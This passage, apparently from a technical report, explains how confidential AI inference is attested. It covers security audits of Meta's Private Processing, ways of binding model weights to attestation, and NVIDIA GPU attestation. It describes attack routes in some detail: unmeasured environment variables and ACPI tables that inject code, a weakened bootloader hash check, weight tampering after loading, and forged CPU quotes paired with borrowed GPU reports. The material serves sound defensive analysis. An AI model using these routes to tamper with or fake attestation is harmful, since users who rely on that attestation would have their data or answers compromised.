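The Trail of Bits team also described how a malicious bootloader could pass every check. In their hypothetical scenario, a Meta engineer slips an altered bootloader into a legitimate update. The genuine bootloader compares all 32 bytes of the hash of each component it loads, while the altered one compares only the first four. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can find a malicious initrd that matches. The launch digest changes, but because the change arrives with an approved update, the new digest goes into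 the transparency log and clients accept it. The altered bootloader behaves normally in every test except one that uses an initrd crafted to exploit it.

This is consistent with the induction, which assumes that an acceptable digest belongs to an honest program. That assumption was weak at the time of the audit, because Meta compiled the bootloader by hand and fetched it from internal storage. The auditors believed a single engineer could have introduced malicious code that even Meta's other security engineers would probably never discover. Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks where each binary comes from.

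### Programs that change after their measurement

A measurement describes a program at one moment, and an attacker may be able to alter the program later. If a machine hashed a whole disk once and read programs from it afterwards, a hostile host could swap the contents in between. Private Processing prevents this with dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks each block of a disk as the machine reads it. Dm-verity arranges the block hashes in a tree, so a single root hash covers the entire disk.

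Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta had nevertheless laid a writable layer over the machine's entire root file system. When a program changes a file, the machine stores the changed version in this layer and reads it from then on, leaving the verified disk underneath unchanged. An intruder who could write files inside the virtual machine could therefore replace any program or setting until the machine shut down. Dm-verity would detect no change, and the launch digest in later reports would stay the same.

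The auditors recommended a read-only root file system with a small separate area for files that have to change. Meta declined, arguing that an attacker would already need privileged access inside the virtual machine, and that the application now runs in a container with limited access to the rest. NCC Group rated the risk as low, which seems fair for an outside intruder, who would first need another vulnerability to get in. But a writable root file system is one more way for a launch digest to go out of date while the machine runs. Meta says it regularly restarts all its confidential virtual machines, which limits the damage because the writable layer does not survive a restart.

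### Environment variables read after the measurement

A virtual machine needs some information that its designers can't know when they build it, such as its network address. In Private Processing, the host supplied this on a small disk image together with certificates and transparency proofs. The virtual machine copied certain files from the image as it started, and no measurement covered those files.

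One of these files contained environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. The virtual machine applied them to a service that ran before the main application. Hess and colleagues found that nothing restricted which variables the file could set (finding TOB-WAPI-13). The file could therefore have set the Linux variable that makes a program load an extra code library before doing anything else, and the virtual machine would have applied it. The same disk image could have carried the hostile library, disguised as a transparency proof, because the copying script accepted any file whose name fitted a pattern.

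To exploit this, an attacker needed access to the host or the ability to change the disk image, which some Meta engineers had. The attacker's code would then run with full administrative rights inside the confidential virtual machine, where it could replace the main service with a copy that leaked users' messages. A client checking the attestation would have seen nothing unusual, because the firmware, kernel and root file system were all genuine and the launch digest was correct. The machines with GPUs had the same weakness, so an attacker could presumably have interfered with the model's answers too.

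Meta fixed the problem by restricting the file's contents. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, which rules out the slashes in a file path. The copying script no longer accepts files by pattern.

The two audits disagreed about how serious this was. NCC Group's auditors found the same unmeasured file but rated the risk low because they were thinking of someone changing network addresses and port numbers undetected. Trail of Bits rated it high after working out that the file could also make the machine run code. The danger of an unmeasured input depends on what the program that reads it can be made to do, and an experienced team can miss that.

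NCC Group recommended including the machine's complete configuration in the attestation. On retesting the system, its auditors accepted that the network settings could not readily be included, because they contain information about Meta's internal infrastructure that may change quickly. Measuring them would also have made verification harder, since settings that differ between machines would give each machine a different measurement, with no single reference value to match. The host therefore still chooses these settings, and the attestation report still omits them. Trail of Bits gives the general rule that a TEE must either measure a piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile. Safety here depends on the checking code, which the launch digest covers.

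### Hardware tables that contain code

An operating system gets its description of the hardware from tables in a format called ACPI. The motherboard's firmware provides these tables on a physical computer, and the host provides them in a virtual machine. The tables can include small programs, which the kernel runs as it sets up each device. These programs can read and write the machine's memory.

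Hess and colleagues found that a hostile host could add a table describing a nonexistent device, along with a program that supposedly initialised it (finding TOB-WAPI-17). The table was not part of the virtual machine's initial memory, so the secure processor never hashed it and the launch digest stayed the same. The team confirmed the problem by adding a harmless table that wrote a recognisable number to a chosen memory address, then finding the number there from inside the virtual machine.

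An attacker would need privileged access to the host, and could then read or change the virtual machine's memory as it started, including its running code. AMD's memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine's own kernel does the reading and writing, and the processor decrypts the data for it as usual. As with the environment variables, the client would have received a valid report with the expected launch digest.

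The auditors recommended that Meta include the tables in the measured start-up. AMD suggested a virtual TPM running at the highest privilege level inside the virtual machine. Meta chose a simpler solution and replaced its bootloader with the modified version of stage0 that it uses today. The initial memory now contains the tables' expected hash, and stage0 checks the tables from the host against it. If the host alters only the tables, stage0 detects the mismatch. If the host also alters the expected hash, the launch digest changes and the client can refuse the connection.

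The public log includes the tables' expected hash. Meta has not published the tables themselves or the command that generated them, and the auditors recommended publishing both.

Trail of Bits expects the same faults to appear in other TEE deployments. It says Meta would have found many of them by testing how the system responds to malicious input and misbehaving components. Ordinary tests tend to miss them because the system works correctly when the host behaves as expected.

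### What the host can still send

The host also controls which devices a virtual machine sees. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could attach an unrequested network card, which the virtual machine would switch on automatically. The card had no network address but otherwise worked. Hostile code inside the machine could have used it to send out private data, and the host could have used it to attack the driver. The auditors rated this a medium risk, higher than the unmeasured environment file, and listed it among their three most notable findings. Meta added rules that prevent the machine from creating such network devices.

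A virtual machine still needs its host, so the host remains a source of unmeasured input. Meta says the base system now has no network interfaces and exchanges traffic with the host through a small number of controlled paths. Two further channels bring in files. The virtual machine uses one only during startup, for items such as transparency proofs, and closes it before the first client request arrives. The other stays open while the machine runs, because files such as the list of withdrawn releases need regular updates. Software inside the machine checks each file before copying it in. A mistake in the code that checks files from the open channel would give a hostile host a way in long after startup, without changing the launch digest.

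## How model weights and settings enter the measurement

The model is usually the largest thing a virtual machine loads after startup. The launch digest covers only the machine's initial memory, and the inference software reads the weights from a disk once the operating system is running. A provider could therefore substitute a smaller model's weights without changing the launch digest, and the swap could go undetected unless the measured software records or checks the weights file.

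Designers could build the weights into the image that the processor measures, but this is awkward. Tinfoil (2026) explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* that most of its image is the same whichever model it serves, so the company prefers to keep one image and plug in different models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, found a more basic limit in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs have no persistent storage, and a machine can need memory several times the size of its image, so designers have to load large files after the machine starts.

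Designers therefore rely on software that the launch digest does cover. That software can compute a digest of the weights and add it to the attestation report, or it can store the expected digest in advance and reject any weights that don't match.

### A digest computed by the server

In the simpler arrangement, the inference server reads the weights into the virtual machine's protected memory, hashes them, and puts the digest where the hardware will sign it, either in the free field of the attestation report or, on Intel machines, in a measurement register that the server extends. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes this arrangement for secret weights behind an open-source server. The launch digest and a log of files loaded later identify the server's code, which the verifier can read to confirm that it hashes the weights correctly. An altered server could report any weight digest,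 so the verifier can trust that digest only as far as it has checked the code.

The server also has to hash the copy of the weights it will use, since a hostile host could swap the file on disk between hashing and loading. Tinfoil makes the same objection to checking a publisher's signature on the model files after downloading them. Hashing the copy in protected memory prevents the host from swapping the weights after the hash is computed.

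One server image can run any model without a change to the launch digest. This is flexible, but a verifier that checks the launch digest and ignores the weights digest will accept whatever model the provider loaded, even the wrong one.

### A hash tree checked on every read

Tinfoil's Modelwrap, published in February 2026, fixes the expected weights before the machine starts. Tinfoil says it guarantees that a server uses "a specific, untampered set of weights". The code is open source, but this guarantee and the performance figures below are Tinfoil's own claims.

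Modelwrap downloads a particular release of a model from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It computes a hash tree over the image and passes the root of the tree to the machine on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. Dm-verity, the kernel feature that also protects Private Processing's root file system, checks each block of the disk against that root as the inference software reads it.

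The stand-in hash function from the register example can also show how the tree works. It joins two digests, multiplies the result by 7, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose an attacker alters the third block of a four-block weights file.

| | Original file | Third block altered |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the four blocks | 260, 640, 308, 771 | 260, 640, 590, 771 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined | 967 | 967 |
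| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 898 | 838 |
| Root | 671 | 251 |

The measured command line contains the root 671. To check block 3, the kernel hashes it, combines the result with the stored digest of block 4, and combines that with the stored digest 967. It doesn't need to read the other blocks. The altered block produces 251 instead of 671, so the kernel returns a read error and the inference software never receives the block. The attacker could change the stored digests as well, but the calculation would still have to end at 671, which is infeasible to arrange with a real hash function.

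Modelwrap uses blocks of 4 KB and combines 128 digests at a time instead of two. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but the tree above them needs only four levels. The digests should add about 1/127, or 0.8%, to the size of the image, which is what Tinfoil measured. Packing a 554 GB model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and is needed only once. The checks made loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer. After that, according to Tinfoil, the model runs at full speed, because dm-verity does no work once the weights are in GPU memory.

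A customer can run Modelwrap on the same public release and compare the resulting root with the one the server attests. Any change to the weights changes the launch measurement, so a verifier can't overlook it as it might overlook a separate field. As with Tinfoil's containers, each version therefore needs a new reference value. Dm-verity protects only the disk it is configured for, so the measured software must load the model from that disk and have no way to fetch another from elsewhere. A verifier can establish this only by examining the code and its settings.

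### Other files and settings that change the answers

Two servers with identical weights can behave very differently, so a verifier who wants to know what is answering the requests needs evidence about at least six things besides the weights.

| Item | What it does | Why a weights digest may miss it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units that the model reads | It is often a separate file | Hash it together with the weights |
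| Adapters | Add small sets of weights that retrain the model for a task | The original weights file does not change | Hash each adapter and measure the list of those in use |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | It is text that the server adds to each request | Measure it, or record its digest with each answer |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits the server uses for each weight | The server can shorten the numbers after reading the full file | Measure the server's start-up settings |
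| Sampling settings | Control how the server picks each token from the likely ones | They can differ between requests | Measure the defaults and record the values used |
| Routing | Decides which model receives a request | The router may run on another machine | Attest the router as well as each model server |

Temperature, a sampling setting, shows how much can change without touching a weight. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the server picks token i with probability

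P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the server picks the likelier one about 88% of the time at T = 1 and about 73% of the time at T = 2. Over an answer of several hundred tokens, such differences add up.

Tinfoil's image includes the model's configuration files along with its weights, so the root hash covers both. The hash doesn't determine settings that arrive with a request or that the inference software can override when it starts. For those, the verifier has to know what the measured code accepts and from whom. In Private Processing, for example, the routing code is in the orchestrator, which the phone verifies.

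### What a digest shows about secret weights

Anyone can download a public model and compute its digest, but if a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders have to take the reference value from the company. Imamura traces the problem to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who observed that a digest identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about what the program does. The same limit applies to a model's digest.

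A bare digest is still useful. If every customer receives the same one, the provider is not loading special weights for any of them. If it matches the digest that an auditor recorded during testing, the server loaded the weights that the auditor tested. Modelwrap offers this assurance for private models. The owner builds the image and can encrypt the disk so that only an attested machine receives the key. But neither the digest nor a change in it indicates anything about the model's quality, because the digest changes completely whether someone retrains the model to ignore safety instructions or corrects a single weight.

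Schnabl and colleagues attach test results to the digest of a model's weights. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a TEE, and the model's owner sends encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, produces an attestation that ties the score to the digests of the weights, test code and questions, and publishes it in a transparency log. The server that later answers users looks up the audit and stops if its weights have a different digest. With each answer, it sends an attestation linking the prompt and response to the model and its score.

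Users of this scheme must trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. That would weaken confidentiality, because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose the weights and the questions.

The prototype ran a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with weights cut to 4 bits, on CPUs because the TEE required them. It was slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without a TEE. With the TEE, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, but in its price table that figure is for CPUs without the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with their own protected mode could reduce the overhead to about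 five times.

Their design also lets an auditor test a quantised copy while the owner deploys the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. I would not rely on this for a safety test, because the copy can behave differently from the original. In their experiment, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap to precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

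Imamura's similarly named scheme, from October 2026, assumes that the developer may lie about what a digest represents. An audit program with public code examines the secret material inside a TEE, and the resulting certificate ties the digest of that material to the audit's settings and verdict. For ordinary software, but not for weights, a second program in a TEE compiles the source code and certifies which finished program it produced. If the digest in the certificate matches the one from the running server, the verifier concludes that the server loaded the weights that achieved the stated score.

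The verifier has to trust the chip vendor and the public audit code, but not the developer's description of the model. Imamura notes that a developer can still run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so he advises verifiers to prescribe the audit they want. He also recommends that a neutral party host the audit machine, since someone with physical access might extract its signing key. If the vendor later withdraws trust from the machine's patch level, the developer has to run the audit again. There is little evidence that this works for language models. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python scripts, using an older Intel TEE, and he reports no overhead measurements.

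### Attesting what produced the weights and the answers

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests individual operations on a model, including training, fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and answering a question. The prototype uses an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. When the model answers a question, the machine hashes the question, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer, and binds these digests and evidence from the GPU into an Intel quote. In a longer conversation, it adds a digest of the exchange so far.

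A verifier can combine several of these quotes. One might show that a developer fine-tuned a known base model on a particular dataset, and another that the resulting weights produced a given answer. An outsider would then know something about where secret weights came from without seeing them. The fine-tuning definition includes a digest of any adapter, but the question-answering definition has no separate entry for one, so a verifier would need to learn from the measured code whether the server can attach an adapter.

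Training data needs a different kind of digest. A dataset may be too large for protected memory, so the software reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the results:

D = h(b_1) × h(b_2) × … × h(b_n) mod q

where b_1 to b_n are the records, h is a hash function, and q is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so one value covers the dataset however the software shuffles it. Each b also contains the record's position in the dataset. The digest will therefore come out wrong if the host supplies record 7 when the software asked for record 3.

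Chantasantitam and colleagues assume Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as intended and exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. They used the proof tool Tamarin to check the protocol under these assumptions. Their model treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single protected unit, so it doesn't test the connection between them.

Most of the added time comes from hashing the weights. A single answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 43.3 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds on the same machine without PAL\*M's measurements. Hashing took about 27 of the extra seconds, and producing the attestations took less than one. When one attestation covered a conversation of 50 questions, the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or about 13%. For two smaller models, Gemma and Phi, the increases were about 4% and 7%. At the speed measured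 for Llama's 15 GB of weights, hashing the 554 GB model that Tinfoil packed would take about 17 minutes. A service running models that large would therefore want to hash them once, as it loads them, and reuse the digest.

### Weights altered after loading

A digest taken during loading can't reveal a later change. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated such a change on an NVIDIA platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was in use. In one test, the model greatly raised its estimated probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and a user would not have noticed it.

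The attacker generally needs network access to either the server's data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and similar work from the main processor, or its baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain security protections also have to be switched off. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes how a compromised NVIDIA DPU can reach the memory of the server it is supposed to protect.

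NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. CNN consulted two independent hardware experts, who considered the findings credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor.

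CNN did not report whether the server was running the model in a TEE. TEEs such as SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to keep outside devices from writing to a virtual machine's protected memory. The demonstration is strong evidence against relying on a startup check alone on an ordinary server, but much weaker evidence that the same attack would work on a correctly configured confidential virtual machine.

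Attackers can also change memory without direct access to it. Rowhammer attacks read memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Red Hot Cyber's *GPUHammer* (2025) reports such an attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, where one flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two research teams used bit flips on NVIDIA cards to take over the whole host computer. Their attacks work only if the IOMMU, which restricts the memory that devices can reach, is off. It is off in the default BIOS settings.

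Tinfoil checks every disk read and calls this a runtime guarantee, but a model can stay in GPU memory for weeks after its last disk read. A loading-time digest can still establish that the measured software read the expected weights when it loaded the model. This rules out the easiest fraud, putting a smaller model on the disk. To conclude that the same weights produced today's answer, a verifier has to assume that the CPU and GPU memory protections have held since the model was loaded. Reloading the model regularly would shorten that period. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would expose a lasting change, but an attacker could restore the original values before the check. Tests of the model's answers might catch a large change, though probably not one that affects only a few questions.

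### Signed receipts for single answers

An attestation report describes a server, but a customer in a dispute may need evidence about one particular answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such evidence. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF lists as work in progress, and its author works at Cyntrisec, which wrote the reference software.

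Software inside the TEE creates a signing key and places the public key, or a digest that includes it, in the attestation report. After each answer, the software signs a receipt that is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The receipt contains digests of the model files, the request, the response and the attestation report, along with the server's measurements, the time, and any nonce the customer supplied.

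To use the receipt as evidence, a verifier obtains the attestation report and checks:

1. that its digest is the one in the receipt, and its signature leads back to the hardware vendor;
2. that it vouches for the key that signed the receipt;
3. that its measurements match those in the receipt and are acceptable;
4. that the receipt is new, by means of the nonce or a record of receipts already seen.

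The customer can also hash their own copies of the request and response and compare the results.

The third check has a weakness on Intel machines because the draft makes two of the four measurement registers optional, and these are often the ones that identify the inference software. A dishonest server could omit them, and the remaining values would all match. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells verifiers to reject any receipt that lacks a register they need to identify the software.

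Tsyrulnikov states that a receipt proves only that the attested software recorded the response as the model's output for that request, not that it was. The model digest covers the stored files but not the server's calculation, which quantisation or other optimisations may have changed. It covers the tokenizer and configuration only if the provider hashes a list that includes them. The format has no fields for sampling settings or a separate digest of the system prompt, which Tsyrulnikov leaves to a possible later version. Even with such fields, a verifier generally couldn't confirm the sampling settings by rerunning the request, because GPU calculations aren't bit-for-bit identical each time.

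The receipt covers the CPU's TEE but not the GPU, and the draft forbids presenting it as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. It describes one request to one model, so it can't show how a request passed through several models. The attestation is usually made at startup, and the receipt's timestamp comes from the server's own clock. An auditor who arrives later and did not supply the nonce can't tell from the receipt alone when the model answered, or whether the provider has withheld other receipts.

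As of July 2026, Cyntrisec's software could perform the full check only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, its receipts refer to an attestation report from startup, while a different report attests to the signing key. Under Tsyrulnikov's own rules, this isn't proof that the answer came from a trusted execution environment, so he treats those receipts as signed logs.

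## How GPU evidence is produced and tied to the CPU

A GPU does nearly all the arithmetic behind a language model's answer. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have produced their own attestation reports since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A GPU can't form a complete TEE by itself and has to work with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. An outside verifier therefore needs evidence about both devices and a reason to believe that they are working together.

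Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and the company has published only an outline of how the parts interact. The most detailed independent account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They attached an H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, recorded how the driver and the GPU communicated, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some details are still uncertain. For example, the patents and a conference talk about the design differ on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report.

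### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a change to that firmware changes the key. The device identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports.

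As with secure boot on the CPU, a report is still needed after these signature checks, because correctly signed firmware can still be vulnerable. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, adds that anyone with access to the host can change the GPU's security settings.

A program that checks the GPU, often inside the confidential virtual machine, goes through four steps:

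1. It collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root key. Some of them come from the driver, so the program uses its own copy of the root certificate, which a compromised driver can't replace. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the certificates are still valid.
2. It obtains a signed report from the GPU. As *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI systems, describes, the report includes a nonce.
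3. It checks the signature and reads the report's 64 records, each of which holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed manifests of reference values for those versions and compares the hashes.

If everything matches, the virtual machine can switch the GPU into a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

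The driver and the GPU also need a private channel, because the host can observe and alter traffic on PCIe, the connection between them. They agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels, and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the sender encrypts data into a buffer that the host can see, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. An H100 holds the decrypted data in its own memory without encrypting it again. A firewall blocks the host from accessing that memory, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip package to read the memory directly.

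### What the GPU report covers

Intel (2026) includes sample results in the documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service. For each GPU, the results list the hardware model, a device number, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the measurements matched NVIDIA's. They contain nothing about the language model, the inference software or the programs the GPU runs for them, so a provider could load a smaller model into the same GPU and get the same results.

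Evidence about the model has to come from the CPU side, through the measured software that loads the weights. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the GPU fields in Cohere's attestation display establish that the hardware is genuine and its firmware matches the reference values, while the virtual machine's measurements cover the operating system and the approved containers. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, a post by a company that sells confidential GPU computing, claims that the GPU report also includes a hash of the loaded GPU program. Neither the independent description of the report nor Intel's sample contains such a hash, unless Phala means the firmware.

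The GPU's report does not show whether the driver has been altered, even though it identifies the driver's version and NVIDIA supplies a manifest for the driver. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS of Intel machines with H100s on Google Cloud, explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver gives it. The driver itself runs in the virtual machine, where the GPU does not measure it. An altered driver could load genuine firmware, so that every GPU measurement matched, and then tamper with the encrypted channel. A verifier has to rule this out with evidence from the CPU side, such as a measured root file system that includes the driver.

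CENSUS also found that the GPU report doesn't show whether the GPU is in its ready state. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the report doesn't show where the machine is either.

### Checking inside the virtual machine or by a remote service

The outside verifier rarely checks the GPU report without help. Usually, either the virtual machine checks its own GPU or the evidence goes to a service run by NVIDIA or Intel.

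| Arrangement | What the outsider gets | Whom the outsider relies on for the GPU result |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine checks its own GPU, as in Private Processing | A CPU report that covers the checking code | The CPU's signing key, the checking code, and NVIDIA's reference values |
| The client has NVIDIA's service check the GPU evidence, as with Cohere on AMD machines | Raw evidence and NVIDIA's result | NVIDIA's service |
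| Intel's service checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's, as with Cohere on Intel machines | One token from Intel, with NVIDIA's result inside | Both companies' services |
| Intel's service also checks the GPU evidence, using a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier | One token from Intel | Intel's service, and NVIDIA for reference values and revocation |

Every arrangement depends on NVIDIA, which made the GPU and certified its key. A remote service adds the risk that the service is wrong or dishonest, but a client that uses one doesn't have to trust the provider's code for the GPU check.

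Intel calls its combined service composite attestation. A program in the virtual machine collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately and sends both to Trust Authority, which returns a single signed token. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel returns no token. The local verifier does not depend on that service when it checks evidence, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

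A token can be signed even if the platform it describes hasn't passed every check. In one of Intel's sample tokens, both GPUs pass every check, but the CPU's patch level is out of date, and the measurement register that usually covers the inference software appears to be empty. A client that read only the overall GPU result would miss both.

CENSUS warns that a client should compare a token from Intel with the original CPU quote as well as checking the token's signature. Otherwise the client is trusting Intel's summary instead of the hardware's evidence. The researchers advise this because they found a bug during their tests, which they reported to Intel. They considered it an honest mistake, but a client that relied on the token alone would have had no protection against such mistakes.

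### A genuine report from someone else's GPU

The GPU signs only its own identity, measurements and nonce. Nothing in its report identifies the processor or virtual machine it is working with, so a client that receives a good CPU report and a good GPU report may be wrong to assume that they describe one machine.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequence by attacking dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in Intel confidential virtual machines, with a forged CPU report and their borrowed NVIDIA attestation. They ran two applications built on dstack, a host for Jupyter programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

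To repeat this result, an attacker needs access to one suitable GPU, which can be anywhere, and a way to forge CPU evidence. The attacker can forward the nonce to the GPU, so the client sees valid signatures, the expected firmware and the right nonce. The attacker can then answer requests with any model on any hardware.

The GPU report therefore adds much less to a verifier's confidence than a second, independent check would. If everyone who can forge the CPU report can also borrow a GPU report, passing both checks gives the same likelihood ratio as passing the CPU check alone. Similarly, repeating a check adds nothing against a provider with an extracted key.

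Composite attestation doesn't tie the GPU's evidence to the CPU's. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent, and its documentation allows the GPU to be on a remote server. NVIDIA says its own service checks a bundle that combines the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements. A service can check both together without establishing that they came from the same machine.

On an honest machine, software ties the GPU evidence to the CPU. The CPU report identifies the code in the virtual machine, and a verifier who has examined that code knows that it checks the GPU and then sends work to it over the encrypted channel. A hostile host could forward the traffic to a GPU in another building, but if the key exchange authenticates the GPU, the host would not learn the session keys and the distant GPU would still have to do the work. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines,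 therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor for the pair.

CENSUS built such a connection by hand because Intel's composite attestation did not yet work on Google Cloud in April 2025. A server in the virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash in the CPU quote, along with the client's nonce. The client then asked for the GPU attestation over an encrypted connection using the same certificate. Before requesting the attestation, the server confirmed that the GPU was ready, in confidential mode, and not in development mode. The client could therefore conclude that the GPU result had come through the machine described in the CPU quote. However, the server chose the nonce for the GPU report, so the client had to trust the measured server code to choose a new one each time.

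None of this reasoning works if the CPU quote is forged. A forged quote describes software that isn't running, so there may be no code that checks a GPU or sends it the requests. The attacker's server can still return a genuine GPU result when asked for one.

The attack is even easier when the virtual machine checks its own GPU and the client never receives a GPU report. A forger with a CPU key then doesn't need a suitable GPU, because they can falsely claim that the check took place. If the design sends GPU evidence to the client, the forger must at least find a suitable GPU.

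NVIDIA could change the report so that the GPU also signed the identity of the virtual machine at the other end of its channel. This would stop a forger from using a report from a stranger's GPU. It would do less against a forger who rents or owns a GPU and so controls the virtual machine connected to it. That forger could obtain a report tied to the right virtual machine, leave the GPU idle, and answer requests from somewhere else.

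### Tests of the channel between CPU and GPU

Even if the CPU report is true, the virtual machine's connection to its GPU is only as secure as the protection on the traffic between them. Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall around the GPU by trying to read an H100's whole 16 MB range of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned non-zero data fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. Almost all the rest returned zero. The firewall clearly works, but NVIDIA has not publicly documented what the still-readable registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether leaving them open was safe.

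Gu and colleagues then examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The clearest weakness was in the commands the driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts the contents of these commands but leaves other information unencrypted, including markers for the current position in the queue. An attacker who controls the host could change these markers and might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting this information too.

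A second weakness involves a channel for starting secure work on the GPU. The host can alter unprotected pointers and might direct the GPU to different commands, but the GPU checks a signature on each command and should reject altered ones. The signals sent to the driver when a memory-wiping task finishes are also unprotected. Other findings affect only confidentiality. For example, transfer times increase with the amount of data, so they could reveal its size.

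None of these experiments changed a model's answer, and the researchers reported the findings to NVIDIA. The findings are a reason for caution about the channel but weak evidence that someone could use it to substitute a model. The researchers could see least of the path that matters most for substitution, which carries weights, user data and GPU programs through CUDA, NVIDIA's computing software. Much of CUDA is closed source, so they could identify the keys it requests from the driver but had to infer much of how it uses them.

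CENSUS's tests on Google Cloud were less detailed but covered a working cloud service. The basic attestation steps worked as expected, but installing a driver newer than the one specified in NVIDIA's guide crashed the virtual machine. CENSUS also couldn't switch on the feature that divides one H100 among several tenants, and didn't find out why.

### Deployments with several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. The 554 GB model that Tinfoil packed would need at least seven H100s with 80 GB each just to hold its weights. NVIDIA's first confidential-computing software let a virtual machine use only one H100. Chutes, a company that operates confidential virtual machines, describes a later mode, Protected PCIe, that assigns all eight GPUs on a board to one such machine.

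Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone with access to the links, or to the switches that join them, might be able to read or tamper with the traffic. Tampering could change the model's answers without affecting any measurement, because the firmware, the weights on disk and the GPU reports would all stay the same. This attack would take sophisticated physical access, and a provider who wanted to run a different model would have easier ways to do it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), secure communication between H100s has to go through the host instead of NVLink.

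Each GPU signs its own report. Intel's service accepts up to eight in one request and returns a result for each, plus an overall result that is positive only if all of them pass. In one of its samples, the first GPU passes and the second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions don't match the manifests. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so the verifier again relies on measured software to include every GPU that handles the model. Intel's C attestation client stops with an error if it finds an unsupported GPU, while the documentation for the Go version says only that it collects evidence from all supported GPUs.

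### What Blackwell and Rubin change

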